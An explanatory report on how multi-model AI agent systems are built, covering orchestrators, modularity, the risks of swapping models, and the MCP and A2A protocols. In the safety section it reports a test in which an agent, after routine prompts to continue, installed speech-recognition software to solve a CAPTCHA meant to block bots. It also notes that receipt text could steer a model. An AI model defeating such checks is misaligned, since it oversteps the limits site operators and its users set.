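# Interoperability and modularity in AI systems that combine several models

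## What a multi-model agentic system is made of

A multi-model agentic system is software in which several AI models work on one task and take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. The models and the programs they use often come from different companies. Researchers usually call such software a *compound AI system*. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the term first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. The post said that developers were increasingly getting better results from systems of several components than from a language model alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) notes that the term overlaps with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline", and that people often use the terms interchangeably.

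### The parts

A *model* is a trained language model that takes text from a person or a program and only returns text. On its own, it can produce the words "refund approved" but cannot move any money.

To move money, an agent needs a *tool*, a program or data source that it can call, such as a search engine, a ledger or an email service. The model writes a short request, in an agreed format, that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, stresses that running the tool is separate from the model. The software that runs the tool can check, restrict or refuse the request.

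That software is part of the *scaffold*, the code and instructions around a model that determine what input it receives, which tools it can use and when it stops.

An *agent* is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop with tools to work towards a goal. Alenezi describes the loop as a short algorithm. On each pass, the scaffold assembles an input from the current state of the task, stored memory and the current rules, and the model proposes a next step. The scaffold checks the proposal against the rules and repairs it if it breaks any. If the proposal is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, records the result and starts another pass. If it is an answer, the loop ends. An agent that reaches the maximum number of passes stops and hands the task on, for example to a person.

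Systems vary a good deal in how much the model controls. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes *workflows*, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in code, from *agents*, in which the model directs its own steps. An engineer can list everything a workflow might do before it runs, but cannot do this for an agent.

A *router* picks which model handles a request or a step. It can be a few rules, a small classifier or another language model. An *orchestrator* splits a task into pieces, assigns them and combines the results. It may include a router to help assign the pieces. In the typical case that Anthropic describes, the orchestrator is itself a model and decides how to split the task only after seeing the request. A programming task is the standard example, since nobody knows beforehand how many files will need changes. The *worker pool* is the set of models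 the router or orchestrator can choose from.

A *composed system* is several models, agents and tools working together on one task. Control logic coordinates them. According to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), it determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives and how the intermediate results are combined.

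*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents the simplest kind of composed system as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*) without cycles. Each node in *V* is a component, and an edge (*u*, *v*) in *E* means that *v* takes the output of *u* as input. One node receives the user's query and another produces the final answer. Each node that needs a model must also be assigned one. With three models and five such nodes, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible systems with the same graph. An engineer with enough time could test all 243, because a workflow's graph is fixed. An orchestrator in effect creates a new graph for each request, so there is no finite list of systems to test before release.

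### One refund request

Suppose that a company runs an assistant for its employees' travel expenses. The example is invented, and its parts are ordinary ones.

| Part | Job | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Splits requests, assigns the pieces, combines the results; always runs on the large model | The company, apart from the model |
| Router | Picks one of three models for each piece | The company |
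| Small model | Short routine texts, at a low price | Supplier A |
| Document model | Receipts, scans and invoices | Supplier B |
| Large model | Planning and hard cases | Supplier C |
| Ledger server | Gives agents access to the expense records | The company's finance department |
| Email server | Lets agents search and send mail | An email provider |
| Hotel agent | Handles bookings and refunds for a hotel chain | The hotel chain |

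An employee booked two nights at €180 each and cancelled the second in time, but the hotel charged for both. The employee asks the assistant to get the €180 back and correct the expense claim.

The message reaches the orchestrator, whose scaffold adds the travel policy and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the large model at Supplier C. The model returns a plan: find the charge, find proof of the cancellation, ask the hotel for a refund, correct the claim, and report back. So a model the company does not operate has made the plan, within limits the company's engineers wrote. One of those limits requires a person to approve any change to the ledger above €500.

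The router then sends the charge lookup to the small model because the task is easy, and the receipt to the document model because it is a crumpled photograph. It follows the company's own routing rules, and the employee doesn't see these choices.

The small model writes a query for the ledger, which the scaffold passes on through MCP (Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data). The ledger server checks whether the assistant may see this employee's records and returns a charge of €360. The search for the cancellation reaches the email server in a similar way, and the provider's access rules apply there. The search returns a confirmation written by the hotel's booking system, so from this point on the company's models are reading text from outside the company.

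The orchestrator now hands the refund itself to the hotel chain's agent, using A2A (Agent2Agent, an open standard by which one agent finds another and gives it a task). The hotel agent, which only the chain operates, decides whether to pay. The company cannot see which model the agent runs on or what refund rules it has. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes A2A's central design choice as "opaque execution", meaning that agents publish what they can do but need not expose their plans, tools or prompts. The company receives only a message that the chain has approved €180 and will pay within five working days.

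Because no money has arrived, the large model proposes recording a pending credit. The scaffold allows this because the amount is below €500, and the ledger server writes the entry. The small model drafts a note to the employee.

At least six organisations ran some part of this errand: the company, three model suppliers, the email provider and the hotel chain. There may be a seventh if the chain rents its model from somebody else.

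The same arrangement would also suit lenders. In *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe a loan process in which some agents extract data from an applicant's documents, compute a preliminary credit score and draft a risk assessment, while others check the results against compliance rules. They attribute the reliability of such systems largely to the orchestration layer, which plans the work and validates the results. That is plausible for parts the orchestrator can inspect. In the refund case, it can validate the form of the hotel's answer and compare the amount with the receipt, but it can't see how the hotel arrived at that answer.

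### Why companies combine models

One reason to combine several models is that no model is best at everything. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the company's strongest public model with its rivals. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini leads by 53.9% to 51.4%, though a gap that small is unlikely to justify a second contract.

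Price is a stronger argument. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, costs one eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50. An expense request that used 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 24 cents on Astra and 0.3 cents on Luna, or $24,000 and $300 for 100,000 requests. Most expense requests are routine, so a router that sends only the difficult ones to the large model saves nearly the whole difference, provided it identifies them correctly.

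Another risk is that a supplier drops out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer with one of those or another supplier's model in its worker pool could carry on. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

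An outage can take down all of a supplier's models at once. The usual remedy is to add a second supplier, but this protects less if suppliers tend to fail together. If three suppliers each fail one hour in a hundred, independently of one another, all three are down together for one hour in a million. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed during the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported a different explanation for each: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure issue at Anthropic and an outage at the Memphis compute centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI also apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis failure. No public information has confirmed a common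 cause. Still, companies that sell competing models may rent the same machines, so a customer's three suppliers may not fail independently.

The last reason is that some of the parts already exist. The ledger and the email system were there before the assistant, and the hotel chain built its agent for its own purposes. Connecting to them takes less work than rebuilding them, and rebuilding the hotel's agent is not an option. Products increasingly support such connections. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that 20 supported MCP and six supported A2A.

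Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest solution possible and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It argues that a single well-prepared model call is usually enough for many applications, and that agents bring higher costs and can compound errors. Switching suppliers is also harder than a diagram of interchangeable boxes suggests. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In 47% of cases, the company had replaced the model in a running application within the past year, and 70% of those replacements took weeks or more of extra engineering.

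### One model with tools, many copies of one model

Two other designs resemble a composed system. The first is a single model that calls tools. Some definitions in the literature would include it, since they require only a language model plus external components. But if the expense assistant ran on the large model alone, one supplier's training and safeguards (the filters and access rules that keep a model from causing harm) would apply to every plan and every reading of a receipt. To learn how the assistant treats a forged invoice, an engineer would need to examine only that model, whereas with three models behind a router, the treatment depends on where the router sends the invoice.

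The second is a team of copies. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, under one lead agent. If they all run on the same model, the system has many agents but only one model. The copies can divide the work, and they will not always agree because each sees different text. But they share blind spots, so a misleading sentence in an email that fools one copy will probably fool the next. This makes a vote among copies weaker evidence than a vote among different models. The system's graph can be the same in both cases, with only the assignment of models to nodes differing.

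It is harder to tell from outside whether a product combines several models. A product with many named agents may depend on one supplier. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, which is listed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, picks its model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. Of the 30 agents in the index, nine explicitly let the user choose between suppliers, and most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, warns that a price change, an outage or a "safety regression" in one model could therefore cascade across hundreds of agents. A call to one named model can also reach a different one. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a query, Anthropic often routes it automatically to a less capable model.

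Control is divided even when a business builds an agent on a single vendor's platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* calls the result a "joint product" in which neither side can fully control or see the other's contribution. The expense assistant involves more than two parties, and its refund request leaves three questions open. What conventions must the parts share before the ledger, the three models and the hotel chain's agent can work together, and before anyone can replace one of them? What can we learn from testing the whole assistant if the router may pick a different model tomorrow and the hotel chain can change its agent without notice? And if the €180 never arrives, or the ledger is wrong, what follows from the fact that nobody controlled the whole system?

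## Modularity: when a model can be replaced without changing the rest

A *module* is a part of a system that engineers can change or replace without changing the other parts. Whether the three models in the expense assistant are modules depends on the assumptions about them built into the rest of the software. They look like modules because the router already picks a different one for each piece of work.

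### Hidden decisions, weak links and design rules

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of lines, makes every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. In one design, each processing step (input, shifting, sorting and output) is a module. These modules all depend on the same memory layout, with four characters packed into each machine word, so an engineer who changes the packing has to change every module. In the other design, a single module stores the lines and returns individual characters on request, so only that module has to change.

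Parnas called the principle *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. The two designs could even produce the same running program, but they differ in what an engineer must know before changing a part. Parnas also criticised his own better design because its shifting module specified an order for its results that the other modules did not need. This ruled out replacements that would have worked.

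Most diagrams of composed systems are flowcharts, and Parnas derived the worse design from a flowchart. The expense assistant has separate parts for looking up charges, reading receipts and drafting notes, but this division does not by itself hide the details of one part from the others. If the orchestrator, the router and the ledger check all contain code that depends on how the document model writes dates, replacing that model means changing all three.

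Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, treated separation as a matter of degree. He imagined a perfectly insulated building in which well-insulated walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours each room has a single temperature, and after a few days so does the building. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of *r*ᵢⱼ form square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's long-run behavior.

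Language models don't fit this picture well in one respect, because two parts can be strongly linked even when little text passes between them. For example, three words in the comment field of a receipt, such as "approved by finance", could change everything the large model does next.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark added an economic analysis in *Design Rules* (2000), a study of the computer industry. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, which presents an example from the book, distinguishes hidden modules from visible ones. Design decisions in a hidden module do not affect other modules, while visible modules embody the *design rules* that the designers of hidden modules must obey. A hidden module gives its owner an option, because engineers can try several replacements and use the best, or keep the old module if none is better. In the assistant, the format of a receipt record is a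 design rule, and the choice of document model ought to be hidden.

Two parts are *interoperable* if they can work together without custom code for that pair, but this does not necessarily make either part replaceable. The hotel chain's agent interoperates with the assistant through A2A, but the company cannot replace it, because no other agent can issue the hotel's refunds. Conversely, a company may connect its document model to the rest of its system through code that lets engineers swap the model in an afternoon, even though that code follows no public standard and connects to nobody else's system.

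### Three tests for a replacement

A replacement model must first accept the same calls and return answers in the same form. Software can check this automatically, but it is a weak test. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives the example of a stack and a queue that both have a "put" and a "get" operation. A stack returns the newest item and a queue the oldest. A type checker may accept either in place of the other, but a program written for a stack will probably go wrong with a queue.

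They therefore proposed a stronger requirement. If a property φ(*x*) is provable about every object *x* of type *T*, then φ(*y*) should hold for every object *y* of a subtype *S*. A substitute must therefore satisfy the full specification of the part it replaces. This includes the *behavioural contract*, which states what the part will and will not do, beyond the form of its messages. A stack can replace a "bag", whose "get" may return any item, because the bag's contract allows "get" to return the newest item. A looser contract allows more replacements but gives callers fewer guarantees.

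Liskov and Wing also warned about extra abilities in a replacement. These are harmless if an object's only user never calls them, but they matter when several users share the object. A new document model that also corrects the ledger might meet every requirement for reading receipts and still cause problems for the finance department.

Nobody can prove such properties of a language model, so its contract has to state a rate that engineers can measure. The company might require the document model to leave the amount blank for at least 99% of receipts with an illegible total. If it tests the model on 300 such receipts, chosen at random, and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the model meets the requirement. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company must repeat the test for every replacement.

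Contracts of this kind are rare. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) criticise agents for advertising their capabilities through "unverified, non-binding natural language descriptions", in contrast to the machine-readable descriptions of web services. This slightly overstates the advantage of web services, since their descriptions mostly specify the form of a call and much less about behaviour.

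The last test is whether any other part of the system relies on something the old model did that the contract didn't specify. Engineers cannot check this by examining the new model alone, because the dependence is in other parts of the system. The problem predates language models. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described it in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), summarizing the entanglement of machine-learning parts as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge.

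Suppose the company replaces its document model. Both models return a date, a merchant, a currency and an amount. When a crease runs through the total, the old model leaves the amount blank, and the scaffold sends any receipt with a blank amount to a clerk. The new model fills in its best guess, so the scaffold no longer sends those receipts to the clerk.

The format of the answer is unchanged, so no error message appears. If the contract required a blank for an illegible total, the new model violates it, and a test with creased receipts would reveal this. If nobody wrote that rule down, the new model does not violate the contract, but the clerk's queue no longer works because it depended on the old model leaving those totals blank, and people may mistake the empty queue for an improvement.

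A replacement model can also raise the accuracy score while letting more errors through. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 receipts are illegible. Both models read the rest correctly, but the old one leaves the illegible amounts blank for a clerk to check, while the new one guesses and is right four times in five. If blanks count as errors, accuracy rises from 98% to 99.6%. But the scaffold now accepts 400 wrong amounts, and the €500 approval rule stops only the large ones.

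### What happens when engineers swap models

The mildest replacement is a newer version of the same model with the prompt unchanged. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this on the narrow task of grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. One prompt asked for the grade directly. Another asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a fixed list of questions, and software derived the grade from those ratings. On the 2019 test set, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the assessors from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the question list. Agreement changed more across versions of the open-weight Qwen family. Under the question list, it was 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B,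 15.2% for Qwen3-8B and 56.4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

An upgrade can also raise a model's average score while making it worse at some questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the name of the model. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. This procedure produced almost no false positives when they shuffled the version labels at random. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, yet 6% of the problems became reliably worse. Across all the upgrades and subjects, the share ranged from 4.4% to 15%. Routine work would probably show less change, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models neither succeeded nor failed completely.

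In one of their tests, which measured instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking. When the marking forgave small differences of format, the gap was 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not have noticed these differences, but they would have affected software that parses the output.

Engineers cannot easily predict which answers will get worse when a model is updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals available while a model is answering and found none that works universally.

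When a system changes supplier, prompts written for the old model may not suit the new one. Wang and colleagues named this problem "model drifting" in 2025, and *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises it as a prompt optimised for one model being suboptimal on another. Such prompts can still help. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on others, in 49 pairings. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a mean change of −1.4% on a test of logical inference. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts cut to the minimum for one of six models usually worked on the other five, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all the others.

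Results for scaffolds, which many researchers call *harnesses*, vary more widely. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that automatically builds a scaffold for a given model, and applies it to security work. A scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points, compared with 32.2 points for Gemma's own scaffold, but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. In *VERSE* (2026), the average benefit of ten tuned scaffolds fell to about zero when the model changed.

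In other, more encouraging studies, scaffolds tuned for one model also improved the performance of others. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash helped three other models on programming tasks, though the gains ranged from 0.3 to 17.3 points. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), one tuned for Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. In *MemoHarness* (2026), one tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex improved the performance of all six other models tested.

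The studies measure these gains by comparing a borrowed scaffold with the new model's default one, but a company replacing a model wants to know whether its system will go on working as before. With the *MemoHarness* scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.583. The scaffold helped Claude, which scored 0.530 without it, but a company that replaced GPT-5.3-Codex with Claude would still lose 22 points.

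*VERSE* suggests that scaffolds carry over when they fix mistakes that many models make, such as bad quoting in shell commands, rather than one model's quirks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined PI, a minimal scaffold that sets no time limit on commands. This suits GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limit on more than half of its commands. Kimi K3 set none on an image-editing command that hung, and it waited in silence until the 40-minute deadline. Under another scaffold, openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds, and Kimi diagnosed the fault and finished the task. So PI works best with a model that sets its own time limits, but its interface does not mention this. The comparison rests on one pair of runs, though 34 runs under PI ended in the same kind of silence.

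Models can also depend on scaffolds. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that a model trained alongside its own scaffold solved 35.0% of a set of programming tasks with that scaffold and 24.7% with a third-party one.

Some behaviour does survive a swap. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents remained compliant after pressure, and the rates for the three models tested were all high, from 93.8% to 97.1%. The worst model still failed more than twice as often as the best (6.2% against 2.9%).

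Parnas held that the instructions for calling a routine belong in the same module as the routine, and most of these findings fit that rule. For a language model, this means keeping the prompt, parser, time limits and retry rules with the model behind one interface, and replacing the whole bundle together. *Reinforcement Building* supports this approach, since every model gained most from its own scaffold and building one took only a few hundred training episodes. Most model replacements in the survey that Marshall reported took weeks or more of extra work, and much of that work may have gone into finding out what belonged in the bundle.

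### The safety case for modularity

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the fullest argument that modularity makes AI safer. Drexler proposed *Comprehensive AI Services*, a growing collection of systems, as an alternative to a single all-purpose agent. Each system performs a bounded task, and together they cover whatever a general intelligence could do, including developing new services. The argument relies on narrow parts being easier to test, limit and replace. It also depends on safe parts making a safe whole, which does not follow automatically.

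The premise about testing is the most secure. The company can collect real receipts, ask people to read them and compare the results, whereas it has no such test for "help employees with anything". But a document model today is usually a general model assigned a narrow task. It could also write software or follow an instruction printed on a receipt, and nobody can list all the photographs it might receive. Drexler replies that a model with broad knowledge can still be given a bounded task. If the scaffold discards everything except four fields, the model can return a wrong amount but not a program. The grading study supports this modest version of the premise. Because the task was narrow, Yu and colleagues had human grades for comparison and could detect a drop of 20 points, although they could not have predicted the drop from the task's narrowness.

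A component with a narrow job also needs few permissions. The document model doesn't need to send email, so the company can deny it access to the email tool. Alenezi would require a rule check before every action with outside effects. These limits stay in place when the model is replaced because they are not part of the model.

Restraint that comes from a model's training is less dependable. In a test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was run under three different scaffolds. Each time it encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent a standard message to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the check and passed it. This was a single task, but the model was the same in all three runs, and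 two routine messages were enough to make it abandon its restraint.

Critics of Drexler doubt that companies will keep the limits tight. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems free to act will outperform systems that only give answers, so competition will favour wider permissions. The orchestrator already illustrates this pressure, because it needs access to the whole request to plan it. Drexler argues that planning can itself be a bounded service that proposes options for people to choose from. That is practical for expense claims, where waiting for a clerk's approval does little harm, but much less practical for work that customers buy because it is fast.

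The evidence on swapping models most weakens the premise that narrow parts are easy to replace. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model may find that the substitute fails in other ways, and it may have little time to check. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could not wait weeks for new prompts. The best reply is that modularity lets a company prepare. If the document model sits behind a stable interface with a written contract, engineers can send the same receipts to a second model, compare the answers, and keep that model ready with its own prompt. The comparison would also have exposed the guessed amounts before they reached the ledger. But with two suppliers for each of its three models, the company would have to maintain six sets of prompts and tests, and rerun the tests for any model that its supplier updates.

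## Interoperability: how MCP and A2A let parts work together

A company can decide how its own document model returns a receipt, but it doesn't control the email provider's server or the hotel chain's agent. The assistant can use them only because their builders follow rules that many companies share. Builders can use such rules to agree on three things.

| Agreement on | Question | In the refund request |
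|---|---|---|
| Form | Can the receiver's software parse the message? | The amount is a number and the currency a three-letter code |
| Meaning | Do both sides take the message to describe the same thing? | 180 is the sum the hotel will pay back to the employee's card |
| Authority and purpose | May the sender ask for this, may the receiver do it, and to what end? | The assistant may settle this claim, and the hotel may use the booking data only for the refund |

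Engineers often call agreement on form *syntactic* interoperability and agreement on meaning *semantic* interoperability. MCP and A2A deal mainly with form, so a message can follow either protocol perfectly and still have an uncertain meaning. Two agents can also agree on what a request to transfer money means when neither has permission to make the transfer.

### What a shared interface saves

Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that before A2A, connecting agents from two companies' systems took custom code for every pairing. Connecting agents to tools poses the same problem. If each of *m* agents needs its own connector to each of *n* tools, engineers must write *m* × *n* connectors. With a shared interface, they write one client for each agent and one server for each tool, or *m* + *n* in all. For 30 agents and 40 tools, that is 70 pieces of software instead of 1,200.

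The saving is *mn* − (*m* + *n*) = (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1. It is zero for two agents and two tools, and negative for a single agent. A company with one assistant therefore gains only because other people have already written servers it can use.

Engineers could instead keep the existing protocols and translate between them. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, compared eight agent protocols and related formats and found that none worked with the others. Translating between every pair would take 28 translators. Sharma and colleagues also argue that translators break as protocols change and give attackers another target, as happened with the bridges that connect blockchains. They propose a small set of common standards built on existing web technology rather than one compulsory protocol, and cite the elaborate OSI network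 model, which lost to the simpler TCP/IP.

Their warning about fragmentation has proved only partly right. IBM's rival to A2A merged into it in August 2025. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a plan for connecting automated laboratories, describes a field settling on two complementary standards, with MCP connecting agents to tools and A2A connecting agents to each other.

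The formula *m* + *n* overstates the benefit of a shared interface in two ways. It assumes that everybody uses the same version, which is rarely true for long. It also counts only the software that handles the format of messages. If each agent must still agree with each tool on what "approved" means, *m* × *n* agreements may remain to be made.

### An MCP tool call

MCP uses dates as version numbers. The current version is 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the part of an agent's scaffold that calls those tools. They exchange messages in JSON, a text format made up of named fields.

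In the refund request, the assistant has to find the hotel charge in the ledger. Its client first sends the ledger server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, according to the specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A *schema* is a machine-readable statement of the fields a message may contain and their types. The ledger server might offer `find_charges`, with a one-line description and a schema that requires an employee number. The list may vary with the caller's permissions, so the server can leave out a tool for deleting entries. The reply also gives the number of milliseconds for which the client can reuse the list before it needs refreshing. A value of 300,000 would allow five minutes.

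The scaffold adds the names and descriptions to the model's input. The small model chooses `find_charges` and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call:

```
POST /ledger HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_charges
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "find_charges",
   "arguments": {"employee": "E-2041", "type": "hotel"},
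   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}}}}
```

The request is self-contained, so a server can answer it without any earlier exchange with the client. Its `_meta` field holds the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which here include "elicitation", the ability to ask the user a question.

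The lines above the JSON are headers, which a gateway (a machine that a company's traffic passes through) can read without opening the message itself. The finance department could use a gateway to let the assistant call `find_charges` but block `delete_entry`. When announcing the release candidate for this version, Model Context Protocol (2026) said that servers reject any request whose headers and body do not match, so a client cannot label a deletion as a search.

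A server can also specify arguments for clients to copy into headers, provided they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. If the ledger recorded amounts in whole cents, the gateway could read them from a header and enforce the €500 approval rule itself.

The server's reply has a `resultType` of "complete" and contains the result as text, often with a structured version for software. If the tool has an output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did. The server returns a protocol error if the tool doesn't exist. If a date is badly formatted, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass this result to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again.

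Correcting the expense claim may take several calls, and the protocol does not link one call to the next. The server can link them with a *handle*, a piece of text that identifies the draft correction. For example, a call to `open_correction` might return `corr_8f2a`, which the model includes in each later call so that the server can look up the draft. The server should check the caller's permission every time, because knowing the handle does not give anyone the right to change the draft.

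The MCP maintainers prefer handles to hidden session data because a model can read them, combine them across tools and pass them from step to step. The drawback is that the system's record-keeping depends partly on text that models copy. If the router gives the next step to a different model and the scaffold leaves out the handle, that model cannot continue the draft. If two drafts are open and the model copies the wrong handle, the server receives a well-formed request from an authorised caller and corrects the wrong claim.

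A tool sometimes needs input from the user before it can finish. For example, the finance department might want employees to confirm every correction. The server then answers `submit_correction` with a `resultType` of "input_required" and a question, such as whether to reduce the claim from €360 to €180. It can add a string called `requestState` containing whatever it needs to continue. The client gets an answer and resends the original call with a new identifier, the answer and an exact copy of the string.

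Because the string travels through the client, someone could alter it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions or business logic, the server must also protect it cryptographically against tampering. The page recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request in the string. These measures don't stop a client from using the same string twice, so a ledger that must record a credit only once has to enforce that rule itself.

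Lost connections create a similar risk. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client whose connection breaks before the reply arrives must send the request again under a new identifier. The server may already have carried out the first request, so sending it again could create a duplicate ledger entry, although repeating a search would do no harm.

The client may gather the answer from the user "or other sources", which could include another model, so an answer of "accept" does not prove that a person approved the correction. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

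### Why MCP dropped sessions

MCP's previous version, 2025-11-25, required a handshake at the start of every connection, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The client and server exchanged their versions and capabilities, and the server could issue a session identifier, which the client then attached to every later request. This suited MCP's early use, in which one application connected to a program on the same computer.

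It suited large online services less well. A busy service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. A session tied each client to the copy that had issued its identifier, so operators had to route all of the client's requests to that copy and maintain a store of session data that every copy could read. Under the new version, any copy can handle any request, so the load balancer can send requests to each copy in turn.

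Asking users questions was also difficult, because the server had to hold a connection open until the answer came. The database company Supabase gives an example in the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). Its server kept no session data, so it could not easily ask users to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. The "input_required" reply makes this possible.

The redesign broke existing software, and even early adopters of the new version could run into errors. The new reply was spelled "inputRequired" in the release candidate's announcement but "input_required" in the final specification, so a program that checks for an exact match with one spelling would not recognize the other.

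To make later changes less disruptive, the same version introduced a minimum of twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. New features must also have a matching scenario in the project's conformance tests before they become final. A *conformance test* checks that software follows a protocol's rules, but not the quality or safety of what it does, so a ledger server could pass every test and still return the wrong amount.

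### An A2A exchange

An MCP client specifies the call it wants. A2A is for handing over tasks like the refund, where the company knows what outcome it wants but not what steps the hotel chain must take. Rijo gives 1.0.1 as the stable version of A2A in November 2026, with 1.1 as a release candidate. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that now houses both protocols, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the guides from 2025 is wrong in its details.

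The exchange begins with an *Agent Card*, a JSON file that the hotel chain publishes at a fixed location on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card contains the agent's name and provider, the ways a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills with descriptions and example requests. It also lists the available connections in order of preference, and the company's client uses the first one it supports. The client must already know the chain's web address or find it in a private directory, since A2A has no standard way to search for agents.

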